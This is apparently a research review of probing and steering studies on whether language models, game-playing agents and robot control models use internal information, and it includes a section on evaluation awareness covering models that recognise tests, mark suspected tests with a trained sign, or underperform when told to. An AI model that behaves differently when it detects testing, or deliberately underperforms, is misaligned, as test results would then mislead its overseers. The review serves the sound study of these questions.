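The perfect score for the key is evidence of very little computation, because the prompt states whether the agent has it. This statement is the last line of the prompt that Arghal and colleagues printed for their mazes with keys, immediately before the tokens where the probes read. The grid also shows whether the door is locked, so the floor for both facts is 100%. The agent's position takes slightly more computation, since the model has to combine the agent's symbol with the row and column labels. A random guess at the position would be right only 2.6% of the time.

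Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes actions more consistent with the agent's information without giving it a sharper estimate of its state. The decoded position does become less precise. The smaller gap is harder to interpret, because a vaguer belief tends to reduce the gap even when the agent's actions don't change. Suppose that in the example the probes gave each position a 50% chance. Going right and going up would both have an expected value of 5, so the gap for going up would fall from 0.8 to zero although the agent did the same thing. The value of knowing the position would rise from 0.6 to 1. The reported results also show a smaller R and a larger I.

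The expected regret has no such built-in tendency to fall. In the example, it falls from 1.4 to 1 if the agent goes up but rises from 0.6 to 1 if the agent goes right. In the experiment, it fell by much less than the gap did, and for states left out of the probes' training it hardly changed, from 0.700 to 0.670. Recomputing the post-reasoning gap using the beliefs decoded before reasoning would show how much of the drop in the gap comes from vagueness.

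The estimated preferences are also weak. They predicted 29.2% of the model's actions in new states before reasoning and 45.2% after, where guessing gives 25%. Okcu and colleagues fitted the two sets of values separately, so part of the smaller gap may come from a better fit. They also fitted values to a planning program's moves instead of the model's, which raised prediction accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0% in a separate maze with four rooms. They take this as evidence that the activations contain a cleaner ordering of good and bad states than the model's behaviour reflects. But the probe may have learned part of that ordering during training. Even if the activations contain only a position, a probe trained on optimal moves in one maze can learn which positions are close to the goal.

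### Knowing where you are without knowing the way

Okcu and colleagues also asked the model direct questions about its surroundings, such as whether there was a wall to its left. In three decisions where it walked into a wall, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. In another analysis, they stopped the reasoning at many points, made the model choose an action each time, and asked six questions about adjacent walls, the key and the door. When the preferred action changed, the correctness of any of the six answers changed only 2% of the time. All six answers stayed correct in 66 of the 161 changes from a good action to a bad one.

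These results show that errors about the immediate surroundings don't explain most bad choices. The model may take a wrong turn at a junction because it failed to work out the route, even if it made no mistake about the walls, the key or the door. The collisions with walls are clearer cases, because a blocked path is enough to rule out the move. But there are only three collisions, and the model answered the questions in a separate run, so it may not have computed the answer when it chose its move.

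### Changing the text or the activations

To find out what determines the model's action, Okcu and colleagues altered both its written reasoning and its activations. In one experiment, they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. In another, they added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the correct move. They also changed the activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, one layer at a time, using activations from another decision.

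| Change | Forced actions that switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Most of another decision's reasoning | 68.9% |
| Added sentence, when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70% | 100% |
| Added sentence, when that probability was at least 95% | 62.5% |
| All activations at the last 12 tokens, best layer | 20.8% |
| One direction added to those activations | 3.6% |
| Random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
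| A small part of the activations swapped | 0% |

The text clearly has more influence than these edits, but the comparison is uneven. The typical reasoning was about 1,500 tokens long, and editing the last 12 leaves the activations of all the earlier tokens unchanged, so the model can still use them. Transplanted text replaces the reasoning at every layer. The added sentence also names the move, so its effect shows that the model follows a stated conclusion, not that it uses facts about the maze.

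Okcu and colleagues chose the place for the edits because a probe could read from it how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. That strength can be the same whether the model favours going left or going right. The failed edits therefore provide little evidence about whether the model uses its representation of the agent's position, which the researchers didn't try to change. They caution that the information may still influence the action in ways that their edits missed.

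### Hidden facts in strategic games

In the mazes, every fact is visible in the prompt. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied facts that a model has to infer, such as an opponent's habits or hidden card. In the simplest game, two players repeatedly choose between A and B, and the prompt lists the payoffs and all previous choices. The opponent picks A with a fixed probability that the prompt doesn't reveal. The other games were a 20-card version of poker and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b.

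Linear probes usually recovered these hidden facts more accurately than the models stated them when asked. As a baseline, Sobotka and colleagues also trained a linear predictor on the payoffs and past choices. It estimated how often the opponent picks A nearly as well as the probes did, since that takes little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at identifying which of two described types of opponent the model faced, or which strategies form an equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. The probes did better than chance on both, which is good evidence that the models had computed something the raw history doesn't directly show.

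To test whether the models use this information, the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations to make them represent a different opponent strategy. They then checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it makes when the opponent really plays that way. In the two-choice game, they did so in about 70% of trials, where chance is 50%. In poker, the edit had no effect beyond chance on gpt-oss-20b. It also failed in The Chameleon, but the direction had already been a poor way to read the secret word in that game.

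They also calculated the payoff a player would get by choosing the best reply to the decoded estimate of the opponent's strategy. This payoff was higher than that of the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice, and replying to the decoded estimate would have gained 96% of the remaining improvement. Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models' weak point is turning beliefs into actions.

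That conclusion needs a qualification because the payoffs were random. In about half of such games, one choice pays more whatever the opponent does, so estimating the opponent's strategy is irrelevant. In the paper's printed example, B pays 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the opponent picks A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent picks B. Since the models lost something in 95% of all games, they must have lost something in most of these games too, so a large share of the losses can't come from failing to use a belief about the opponent. The 95% also includes very small losses, because a model that gives the worse choice any probability loses a little on average.

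One simpler cause of the losses was Llama's preference for the label A. When the best choice was called A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was called B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. After the researchers swapped the labels, the preference followed the letter A, not the position in the list. So an option's label can override the payoffs when the model chooses, even if its activations contain a good estimate of the opponent's strategy.

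Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but didn't reliably raise their payoffs. This counts against the idea that the information merely failed to reach the part of the network that chooses. The models still had to compare two expected payoffs, under instructions to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. Newer models do better. GPT-5.4 mini would have done better by playing the best reply to its own stated estimate in only 8.5% of games with two choices, though in 28.1% with three. Models that could reason before answering, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly lost the preference for one answer letter.

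### Why might available information fail to guide an action?

Models may contain facts that they don't use. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on medical cases written by physicians. A linear probe separated dangerous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, but the model's answers flagged only 45% of the dangerous ones. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the AUC measures only how well the probe ranks the cases. A model could rank them perfectly and still flag few if its threshold for flagging a case were high.

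Decisions about tools allow a more direct comparison. Whether a problem calls for a calculator depends on who is solving it, just as whether a shelf is within reach depends on the person. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. On arithmetic, Llama 3.2 3B used the calculator for 25% of the problems where it needed one and 31% of those where it didn't. Probes could often read both the need for a tool and the decision to call one from the activations of the four models tested. In late layers, however, the probe directions for need and decision were nearly at right angles, and most mismatches between need and tool use arose between recognising the need and acting. The angle adds less evidence than it seems to, because two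 things that are almost unrelated in a model's behaviour will tend to have unrelated directions. A probe for "needs a calculator" might also be reading only the length of the numbers, which the model could represent without estimating its own ability.

It's also possible that the information does guide actions, but researchers edit it in the wrong place or in too few layers. Changing a single direction can control some decisions. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that adding one direction made eight models switch to a chosen tool in 56% to 78% of new tool pairs. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict, before a model wrote any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Adding or subtracting the corresponding direction at the strongest setting reversed 11% to 79% of decisions in models that reasoned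 first, while an unrelated direction reversed none.

In one example, a user asks for a song and the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model explains that it can't play music. With the direction added, it reasons its way to setting the volume to 100. The edit changed the model's decision to act, but the tool still couldn't play music. Directions like this one represent an action, or a readiness to act, which is close to the output. Examples like this don't show that editing a model's representation of a fact about the environment would lead it to choose the action that suits the new fact, as editing the representation of a disc did in Othello.

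The choice of model may matter too. Both maze studies used gpt-oss-20b, the same model that didn't respond to steering in poker. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because its architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, requires a different technique. Okcu and colleagues note that they had no direction known to work on this model, so they couldn't check that their method was able to change its actions. Its resistance to edits is therefore weak evidence about language models in general.

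The remaining explanation is that the information is in the written reasoning. In the maze, the model initially gave the move it eventually chose a probability of about 0.35. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning, so the reasoning did more than justify a choice already made. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) similarly finds that in other reasoning tasks, the steps up to a certain point shape the answer and the later ones, which can make up as much as 87% of the tokens, hardly affect it. If an agent has written down its position and its route, the last few activations don't have to contain a map, which would explain why the map fades there.

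This seems the most likely explanation for the maze agents, but it can't account for the strategic games, where the open models answered without reasoning. The models' preference for a letter and their failure to compare payoffs explain much of the poor play in those games. The maze experiments also haven't shown that the agent uses the information about the maze in its reasoning, because the text that changed its actions often pointed to a move. To test this, researchers could change only the agent's coordinates in the reasoning, before any move is mentioned. If the agent then chose the move that suits the false position, the written coordinates would be guiding its action. Researchers could also make the corresponding change to the activations at the grid's tokens, across several layers, and see whether the agent starts its reasoning from the new position.

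## Do models represent being tested, or only the format of the prompt?

The agents in mazes and games needed facts about their surroundings. A language model's situation also includes what will happen to its answer: a person may rely on it, or a tester may only score it. If the model behaves differently in these cases, test results will misrepresent its behavior in ordinary use (deployment). Researchers call the ability to tell tests from deployment "evaluation awareness."

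Some evidence suggests that test awareness can change a model's behaviour. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) edited the parameters of three open models along a direction found by a probe. In QwQ-32B, editing one way raised the share of responses whose reasoning mentioned a possible test from 17.7% to 57.9%, and editing the opposite way lowered it to 0.8%. The edits also changed how often models carried out harmful requests, but whether the rate rose or fell, and by how much, depended on the model and the task.

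In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) changed only the wording of the prompt. Across 35 models, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 18.0% to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Lower compliance after a mention of grading therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models behave better when tested, since saying that the situation was real had a similar effect.

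Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests a test, and searching its written reasoning for remarks about tests can miss those it recognises but doesn't mention. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests much more often than Opus 4.5 (45.5% against 12.5%), but it mentioned being tested less often unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%). Probes are attractive here because they don't require the model to be asked about tests or to mention them.

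### Probes trained on statements about testing

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. They built the probe that transferred best from 203 yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" For each question, they recorded the activations at the answer, once with "yes" and once with "no". They then averaged the differences to get a direction, as Lepori and colleagues did for improbable and impossible events. To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of this direction with the activations at every token and averaged the results.

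They did this for all 80 layers and chose the layer that best separated test prompts from deployment prompts in an existing dataset. On that dataset the probe had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, 0.598 for the number of special characters, and 0.517 for a random direction. The probe was also highly accurate on several other datasets of exam questions and users' requests, while probes built from other training data transferred less consistently. On four sets of prompts designed to test models for deception, the first probe labelled between 37% and 100% of the prompts as tests, depending on the set.

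The two members of each training pair differ only in the answer, so the probe didn't learn to recognise a format from the pairs. But the prompts used to choose the layer and measure success did differ in format, so choosing among 80 directions could have favoured one that responds to layout. The random direction didn't have this advantage, because Nguyen and colleagues tried it only at the chosen layer. Length and special characters are also a weak baseline, since they leave out vocabulary and most of the layout. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure, and that the probe misclassified some users' requests as tests when they resembled benchmark maths problems.

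Nguyen and colleagues told the model that it was being evaluated and should answer badly, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. When they added the probe's direction to the activations, the model recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. They suggest that the model doesn't use this representation when it follows such an instruction.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, extended this kind of probe to six models. They used 16 pairs of statements such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator:" and "You are talking to a real user:". At the best layer, every model's probe distinguished honesty-benchmark questions from real users' messages with an AUC above 0.7. But for individual benchmark prompts, the probe's score hardly predicted whether the model would say it was being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the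 six models it was no higher than the highest correlation obtained with random directions. The models rarely mentioned tests, which makes a strong correlation hard to find, but the probes may also have detected something other than testing.

### Separating format from context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined a more direct kind of probe, trained to tell benchmark questions from users' messages. Benchmark questions usually follow a rigid template, such as a question with four lettered options, and users' messages usually don't. Devbunova therefore varied the format and the context separately:

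| | Context: test | Context: real use |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from three benchmarks | Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
| **Casual format** | Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Users' messages |

For instance, a user's message asking why their bread didn't rise could become a multiple-choice question about the most likely cause.

The standard design trains a probe on only the top left and bottom right cells. Format and context always match in those cells, just as the box named last always matched the key's location in the ordinary stories about Anna. Only the other two cells can show whether a probe detects format or context. Devbunova trained one probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the standard way and another on all four cells, so that format no longer predicted context. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests, and the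 shares that perfect detectors of format and of context would label as tests.

| Method | Benchmark format, test | Casual format, test | Casual format, real use | Benchmark format, real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only format | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reads only context | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard probe | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired probe | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

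The standard probe behaves almost exactly as if it detected only format. Prompt length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and users' messages in the probe's training data. Formal tone can't explain it either, because the probe still classified nearly all users' messages as real use after they were rewritten in academic language with their structure unchanged. The results were similar in every layer reported.

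The failure concerns what the probe learned. The activations may contain the context as well, and Devbunova doesn't claim otherwise. The failure doesn't apply directly to the probes of Nguyen and colleagues and Heidari and colleagues, whose training pairs matched in format. Nayan and colleagues tested such directions on Devbunova's prompts, using ten versions of Google's Gemma models. The AUC at each model's best layer was between 0.63 and 0.75, but the average over all layers was 0.51. The best layer ranged from the 2nd to the 47th across models, as you might expect if part of its advantage came from picking the highest of many noisy scores.

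When asked directly, the models did no better. The highest AUC in 32 runs on these prompts was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.508 on these prompts, because it gave benchmark questions and users' rewritten messages the same label.

Nayan and colleagues also report a probe that kept an AUC of at least 0.98 after they rewrote the prompts, and conclude that the representation doesn't depend on format. But the rewrites in their results table add the same instructions to every prompt and leave the original wording and layout in place, so a probe that relied on those would also have kept a high AUC.

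### What the paired design leaves open

The paired probe's 7.2% error is much lower than the standard probe's 94.5%, but the comparison is uneven because only the paired probe had seen rewritten messages during training. More importantly, context is still correlated with other features of the prompts in the four cells. All the real-use prompts, and none of the test prompts, come from one collection of users' conversations. A probe could learn what those users tend to ask about, which rewriting the messages doesn't change. Prompt length could also help, since the dialogue lines are shorter than the other prompts and the rewritten messages are slightly longer.

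The dialogue lines are also a doubtful example of a test. Devbunova calls them a proxy because each is only the first turn of a dialogue, without the rest of the benchmark's task. It's hard to see what in such a line alone would indicate a test. Yet the paired probe labelled all of them as tests, which suggests that it was detecting the dataset.

The paired probe's results on unfamiliar tests suggest the same conclusion. Devbunova gave both probes 920 harmful requests from two safety benchmarks, and neither probe labelled any of them as a test. These requests resemble what a malicious user might write, so a model could reasonably treat them as real use. Still, the result is no evidence that the paired probe found a general representation of being tested.

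A linear probe can usually separate four distinct clusters of activations however you group them. To check whether this explains the paired probe's success, researchers could adapt the control tasks described earlier and train a probe on a meaningless grouping, with benchmark questions and users' messages on one side and the other two cells on the other. If this probe were as accurate as the paired probe, the paired probe's success would show only that the model distinguishes the four sources. For a harder test, researchers could train the paired probe on some sources and try it on tests and conversations from others.

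Researchers can also match the tasks themselves. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish recognising a test by its task from recognising it by its environment, such as an unconvincing reply from a simulated user. They had a model summarise each task in records of their institute's own use of a coding agent, then ran the same tasks in a simulated environment. When models judged which of two transcripts came from a test, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The models could tell the difference when the simulated tasks instead offered opportunities to sabotage safety research, so they apparently relied more on the task than on flaws in the simulation. Souly and colleagues measured answers, not activations, but a probe trained on transcripts with matched tasks would have far fewer irrelevant differences to rely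 on.

### A model that marks what it takes for a test

Even a perfectly matched dataset records only whether a prompt came from a test, not whether the model took it to be one. Donnelly and colleagues tried to label what the model took the prompt to be. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the model further so that its reasoning no longer mentioned tests or the sign, but its answers still used the sign.

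How often the sign appears depends strongly on what is written about testing in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. The table gives the share of answers that contain the sign.

| Prompts | Nothing said about testing | "Evaluation" | "Not an evaluation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge exam (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
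| Real users' messages (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |

Without such a statement, the sign mostly tracks whether a prompt looks like an exam question. It appeared more often on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test item, but slightly less often where the model had suspected that the user wanted to test it.

The researchers then built ten probes from the original model and used them to predict, before the answer, whether the sign would appear. They calculated the AUC separately for each of four sets of prompts, so a general difference between benchmarks and conversations couldn't raise the scores. Just before the reasoning, where the probes worked best overall, the best one had a median AUC of 0.661. It reached 0.794 on users' messages but was close to 0.5 on two of the four sets. Twelve neutral directions, given the same choice of layers, had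 a 95th percentile of 0.692, so 0.661 isn't clearly better than chance.

Another probe reached 0.687 at the first token of the user's message, where the activations can't yet reflect the rest of the message. In BBH, a set of reasoning problems, the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. One direction reached 0.931 on BBH, which is lower than the score from the first word alone.

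That direction came from the same 16 pairs of statements that Heidari and colleagues used. Its median AUC was 0.485, and three other directions based on statements about testing were also near chance, at 0.445 to 0.555. Yet adding the direction to the activations made the sign appear in 37.5% of answers to users' messages, up from 14.8%, and pushing the activations towards deployment lowered the share to 0.9%. A direction can evidently influence a response without predicting when that response will occur naturally. This may be because the statements and the exam-like cues affect the sign through different activations.

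Donnelly and colleagues conclude that current methods for reading activations aren't yet reliable detectors of unspoken test awareness. But the sign is an imperfect standard for judging these methods. The researchers reinforced it using benchmark prompts with the sign and users' messages without it, which largely repeats the two-cell design that confounded the standard probe. The sign may therefore be partly a learned response to format. Training could also have changed the activations enough for probes built on the original model to fail.

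### Is a reliable cue enough?

Even if a model relies on format, the format carries a lot of information about being tested when nearly every multiple-choice question the model receives comes from a test. The word "ski" carries information about the time of year in much the same way. People also recognise exams by cues such as rows of desks, and we still say they know they are in an exam.

The difference appears when the format is misleading. For example, a student may paste a multiple-choice homework question into a chatbot and mention that it's due tomorrow. A model that tracks only the format will respond as it would in a test, while one that tracks being tested should be able to weigh the student's remark against the format. In Donnelly and colleagues' model, a plain statement that there was no evaluation outweighed the format of exam questions almost every time, so the sign of being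 tested doesn't depend on format alone. But the sign remained on 98.3% of those questions after a statement that the model was in deployment. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a deployed model can still be tested.

Test results can mislead whether a model represents being tested or only the format of the prompt. If a multiple-choice format alone makes a model more cautious, a multiple-choice safety test will overstate how cautious it is in conversation. The two cases differ in where else the behaviour should change. A model that responds only to the format should also be more cautious when a student pastes in multiple-choice homework, but not in a test that reads like an ordinary conversation.

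## Do models trained to control robots represent what they can do?

A robot acts in a physical environment, unlike a chatbot, whose situation consists of text. Whether a robot can pick up a mug depends on where the mug is, how far the arm reaches and how wide the gripper opens. Physics determines these affordances, so a gripper that closes 10 cm from the mug picks up nothing, whereas an illegal move in Othello is only forbidden by the rules.

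Many robots now run on vision-language-action models. Developers take a language model that also accepts images and train it on demonstrations, which pair camera images and an instruction with the movements of a robot doing the task. The model learns to output the movement the robot made at each moment. OpenVLA, an open model built on Llama 2, learned from nearly a million demonstrations. For each image it outputs seven numbers: three change the position of the robot's hand, three change its orientation, and one controls the gripper. During training, OpenVLA is never scored on what its movements achieve.

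For models trained to control robots, the input statistics come from images and demonstrations as well as words. If a basket stands in the same place in every demonstration, a model can succeed by finding the basket or by always moving to that place. The basket's location and that place are perfectly correlated, like the key's location and the last box named in the story about Anna.

### Probing a scene that hardly varies

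*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on OpenVLA's activations during ten tasks from LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks that most of these studies use. In each task, the robot had to pick up one of two black bowls and put it on a plate. The probes predicted relations between objects, such as whether a bowl was on the plate, whether the robot was holding an object, and which object it should move towards next. Lu and colleagues put each run entirely in either the training or the test data, so the probes couldn't benefit from training on neighbouring frames of the same run.

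The probes were more than 90% accurate in most layers. A probe can reach that accuracy by always giving the more common answer. Always answering "no" is 95% accurate for a fact that is true in 5% of frames, and the researchers removed only facts that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of frames. But the probes did significantly worse on the input to the first layer, where they could also have learned the more common answer, so the later layers probably contributed something more.

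Lu and colleagues warn that their scenes barely vary. Everything except the bowls starts in the same place, and the robot always takes a bowl to the plate. A probe that detected only the task's progress would get many of the facts right, since the robot always approaches the bowl, then holds it, then puts it down. The labels also don't quite describe affordances. For example, "should move towards the bowl" describes the best action, and no label records what else the robot could have grasped.

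### Predicting what changes next

A camera image already shows where things are, so Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, looked for information about how the scene was about to change. They defined the change over K steps as

change = e_(t+K) − e_t

where e_t is the average of the vectors that represent the patches of the camera image at step t, before the language model processes them. They trained probes to predict this change from OpenVLA's activations at step t, using 400 episodes from four sets of LIBERO tasks. The best probes had an R² of 0.09 to 0.18 for the next step and 0.52 to 0.67 for 30 steps ahead. Changes over a single step are mostly noise, which helps explain the low scores.

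As a baseline, Molinari and colleagues trained probes on e_t alone. The activations gave better predictions in every set of tasks and at every distance in time, and most of the confidence intervals didn't overlap. In 12 of the 16 comparisons, the best probe used the activations and e_t together, as in the conditional probing described earlier. For an early checkpoint of OpenVLA, e_t sometimes gave the better predictions. The activations also had a smaller advantage in versions fine-tuned on LIBERO than in the original model. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, which emerges during training on varied data. The comparison with the early checkpoint fits this, but a single checkpoint is weak evidence of a trend.

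In the theorems about capable agents, a world model must contain information about what different actions would do. Predicting a change doesn't show that OpenVLA has such a model, because each moment in the data has only one continuation. OpenVLA computes its next movement from its activations, so they must contain that movement. If they indicate that the hand is about to move right, a probe can learn from its own training examples how the image changes when the hand moves right, and the knowledge of consequences would then be in the probe rather than in OpenVLA. Adding the model's chosen movement to the baseline's input would test whether this explains the result.

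The baseline is also weak because averaging the patches discards much of the information about which objects are next to each other. OpenVLA's layers combine information from different patches before the averaging, so its activations could predict more than the baseline just because they describe the present scene better.

### What a proposed action would do

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, addressed the problem of single continuations by trying several actions from the same state. They ask whether a physical quantity, such as the height of a mug, satisfies

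quantity after the actions = h · g(u)

where h is the activation vector and g(u) is a vector computed from the proposed actions u. Unlike in an ordinary linear probe, the weights depend on the actions.

They first constructed an example in which this holds exactly. A simple vehicle starts at sideways position p with heading θ. It drives a distance D, and turns along the way add a sideways movement T. Its final sideways position is

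p + θ·D + T = (p, θ, 1) · (1, D, T)

The first vector describes the state and the second describes the actions. Jeong and colleagues used a scrambled version of the first vector as the "activations" of an artificial controller that chose among 671 action sequences. Pushing the activations in the direction their theory gives raised the vehicle's expected sideways position from 0 to 0.134, and doubling the push raised it to 0.255. This confirms the mathematics, but it isn't evidence about trained models, because the researchers put the information into the activations themselves. Jeong and colleagues also prove that suitable activations exist for a broad class of physical systems, but this doesn't guarantee that training produces them.

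For the trained model, they used OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that outputs eight movements at a time. Its task was to put a white mug on one plate and a yellow-and-white mug on another. At 404 moments, they restored the simulator to the same state and tried 32 short action sequences: the model's own and 31 variations of it. They then compared probes that predicted how far each mug would move, testing them on episodes left out of training:

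- From the activations alone, R² was 0.66 to 0.91.
- When the probe added a separate contribution from the actions, it was 0.80 to 0.95.
- When the probe could multiply activations by actions, it was 0.90 to 0.98.

The first result supports the worry about OpenVLA. A model's activations determine its actions, so they can predict much of what will happen even if they contain no information about the other actions it could take.

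The gain from multiplication is more interesting. In an invented example, a mug rises only if the robot is holding it and lifts its hand:

| Holding the mug? | Hand rises by | Mug rises by | Best prediction by addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 cm | 0 cm | −1.25 cm |
| No | 5 cm | 0 cm | 1.25 cm |
| Yes | 0 cm | 0 cm | 1.25 cm |
| Yes | 5 cm | 5 cm | 3.75 cm |

If the four cases are equally common, addition is off by 1.25 cm every time, while multiplying "holding" (0 or 1) by the hand's movement is always right. The third probe's success therefore suggests that the activations contain facts that determine what an action would do in the current state. This is closer to an affordance than the labels in the earlier studies were.

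Jeong and colleagues go further and conclude that the representation encodes what an action will do to the objects. But in the invented example, the activations need to contain only whether the robot is holding the mug, because the probe receives the proposed movement separately and learns its effect from the simulator. The researchers compared different probes on the same activations but did not test the same probe on simpler inputs, such as the image vectors or the time since the start of the task. With only one task, those inputs might predict a lot.

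They also tried to steer the model by changing the activations that its last component, the action head, uses to compute movements. The table gives the median difference in the outcome, in millimetres, between pushing the activations forwards and backwards along each direction. Positive numbers mean the quantity changed as intended.

| Intended change | Best direction found in the simulator | Action probe and action head combined | Action probe alone | Probe for the current value | Random direction |
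|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the white mug | 12.9 | 12.9 | 2.1 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Move the white mug closer to its plate | 12.3 | 11.9 | 7.6 | −11.3 | −1.8 |
| Move the hand closer to the white mug | 9.0 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The combined direction worked as well as the best one found by trial in the simulator, and had the intended effect in 138 of 140 states across seven quantities. When the researchers applied it repeatedly for 2.4 seconds, a forward push left the hand 9 cm from the white mug and a backward push left it 20 cm away, compared with 11.8 cm without a push.

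This shows that researchers can control the robot through its activations, but not that the robot uses its information about the mugs. The probe estimates which movements would raise the mug, and the action head shows which change to the activations would produce those movements. The method would work even if the action head used none of the activations' information about the mug.

The direction for the current value is a more direct test of use, and its effect was often the opposite of the intended one. This isn't clear evidence against use, because a robot whose activations indicate that the mug is already close to the plate might reasonably move it less far. Jeong and colleagues mention such compensation as a possible explanation but didn't test it. A more informative test would be to change the mug's represented position before the robot grasps it, then check whether the hand reaches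 for the false position.

### Steering speed and replaying movements

Some edits use concepts that may come from the original training on language. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons whose contribution to the output favours words such as "slow" or "up", then fixed those neurons at a high value. In simulation, the robot hand controlled by OpenVLA moved on average 28% further when they fixed "fast" neurons this way than when they fixed "slow" ones.

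Häon and colleagues also tested π0-FAST, another such model, on a real arm after fine-tuning it on demonstrations that varied in height and speed without mentioning either in the instructions. Activating six "low" neurons produced the lowest movements, and activating six "slow" neurons the slowest. Activating "high," "fast" or random neurons had little effect, and adding the words to the instruction had a weaker effect than the successful edits. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unedited model's movements, and the researchers recorded what the edited versions would have done. They measured height and speed, but not success at the task. Their controls support a link between word meanings and movements, but "slow" describes how to move rather than what the surroundings allow.

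In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) argue that these models' movements are tied to places and not to objects. They recorded activations while the model π0.5 performed one task, then inserted them while it faced another scene with a different instruction. The robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes and completed the task it was given in only 2.6%. Random changes of the same size did not have this effect. A real robot arm performed the recorded task in 44 of 52 runs with the inserted activations and in 0 of 49 without them. When the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials.

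These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. At every step, the experiment replaced activations in layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer part of π0.5 that generates movements. By those layers, the model has nearly finished computing the movement, so the replacement in effect replays a recorded one. The arm would then go to the old position even if the model had originally found the object by looking at it. Without the inserted activations, the real arm went to the displaced object.

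Changing the instruction gives better evidence about what the models learned from demonstrations. When the task could be inferred from the objects, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96% of the time with no instruction, compared with 100% with the correct one. When the scene was compatible with several tasks, it succeeded 12% of the time with no instruction, compared with 98% with the correct one. π0.5 completed its task in 29 of 30 runs in which it was instructed not to. Linear probes could still distinguish the kinds of instruction with over 99% accuracy, so this is another case in which information is available but has little effect on behaviour.

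Results on changed layouts are mixed. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark on which slightly moving the objects reduced the success of OpenVLA and π0 to zero. *Afford-VLA* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on another benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA succeeded 29% of the time with changed layouts, π0 69% and OpenVLA-OFT 74%. Memorised positions evidently can't explain all of these models' successes, though they may explain many of OpenVLA's failures.

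### Affordances that designers build in

Afford-VLA itself doesn't leave affordances to emerge. Its designers added a separate output that marks where in the image the robot should act. It works as follows:

1. Extra tokens gather information from the image and the instruction.
2. A small network uses them to score each patch of the image.
3. The system averages the visual features of the 16 highest-scoring patches.
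4. The component that generates movements receives this average along with its usual input.

During training, the designers supply the correct regions for many images, and errors in the robot's movements also adjust the scores.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the system separately. On LIBERO, the success rate was 95.4% without the affordance output, 95.9% when the model produced the output but did not pass it to the part that generates movements, 96.5% when the regions came from outside the model, and 97.4% with the full design. Passing the regions to the part that generates movements therefore seems to help, although the baseline left little room for improvement. On LIBERO-Plus, the full system succeeded in 78.9% of tasks with changed layouts, a few points more than OpenVLA-OFT.

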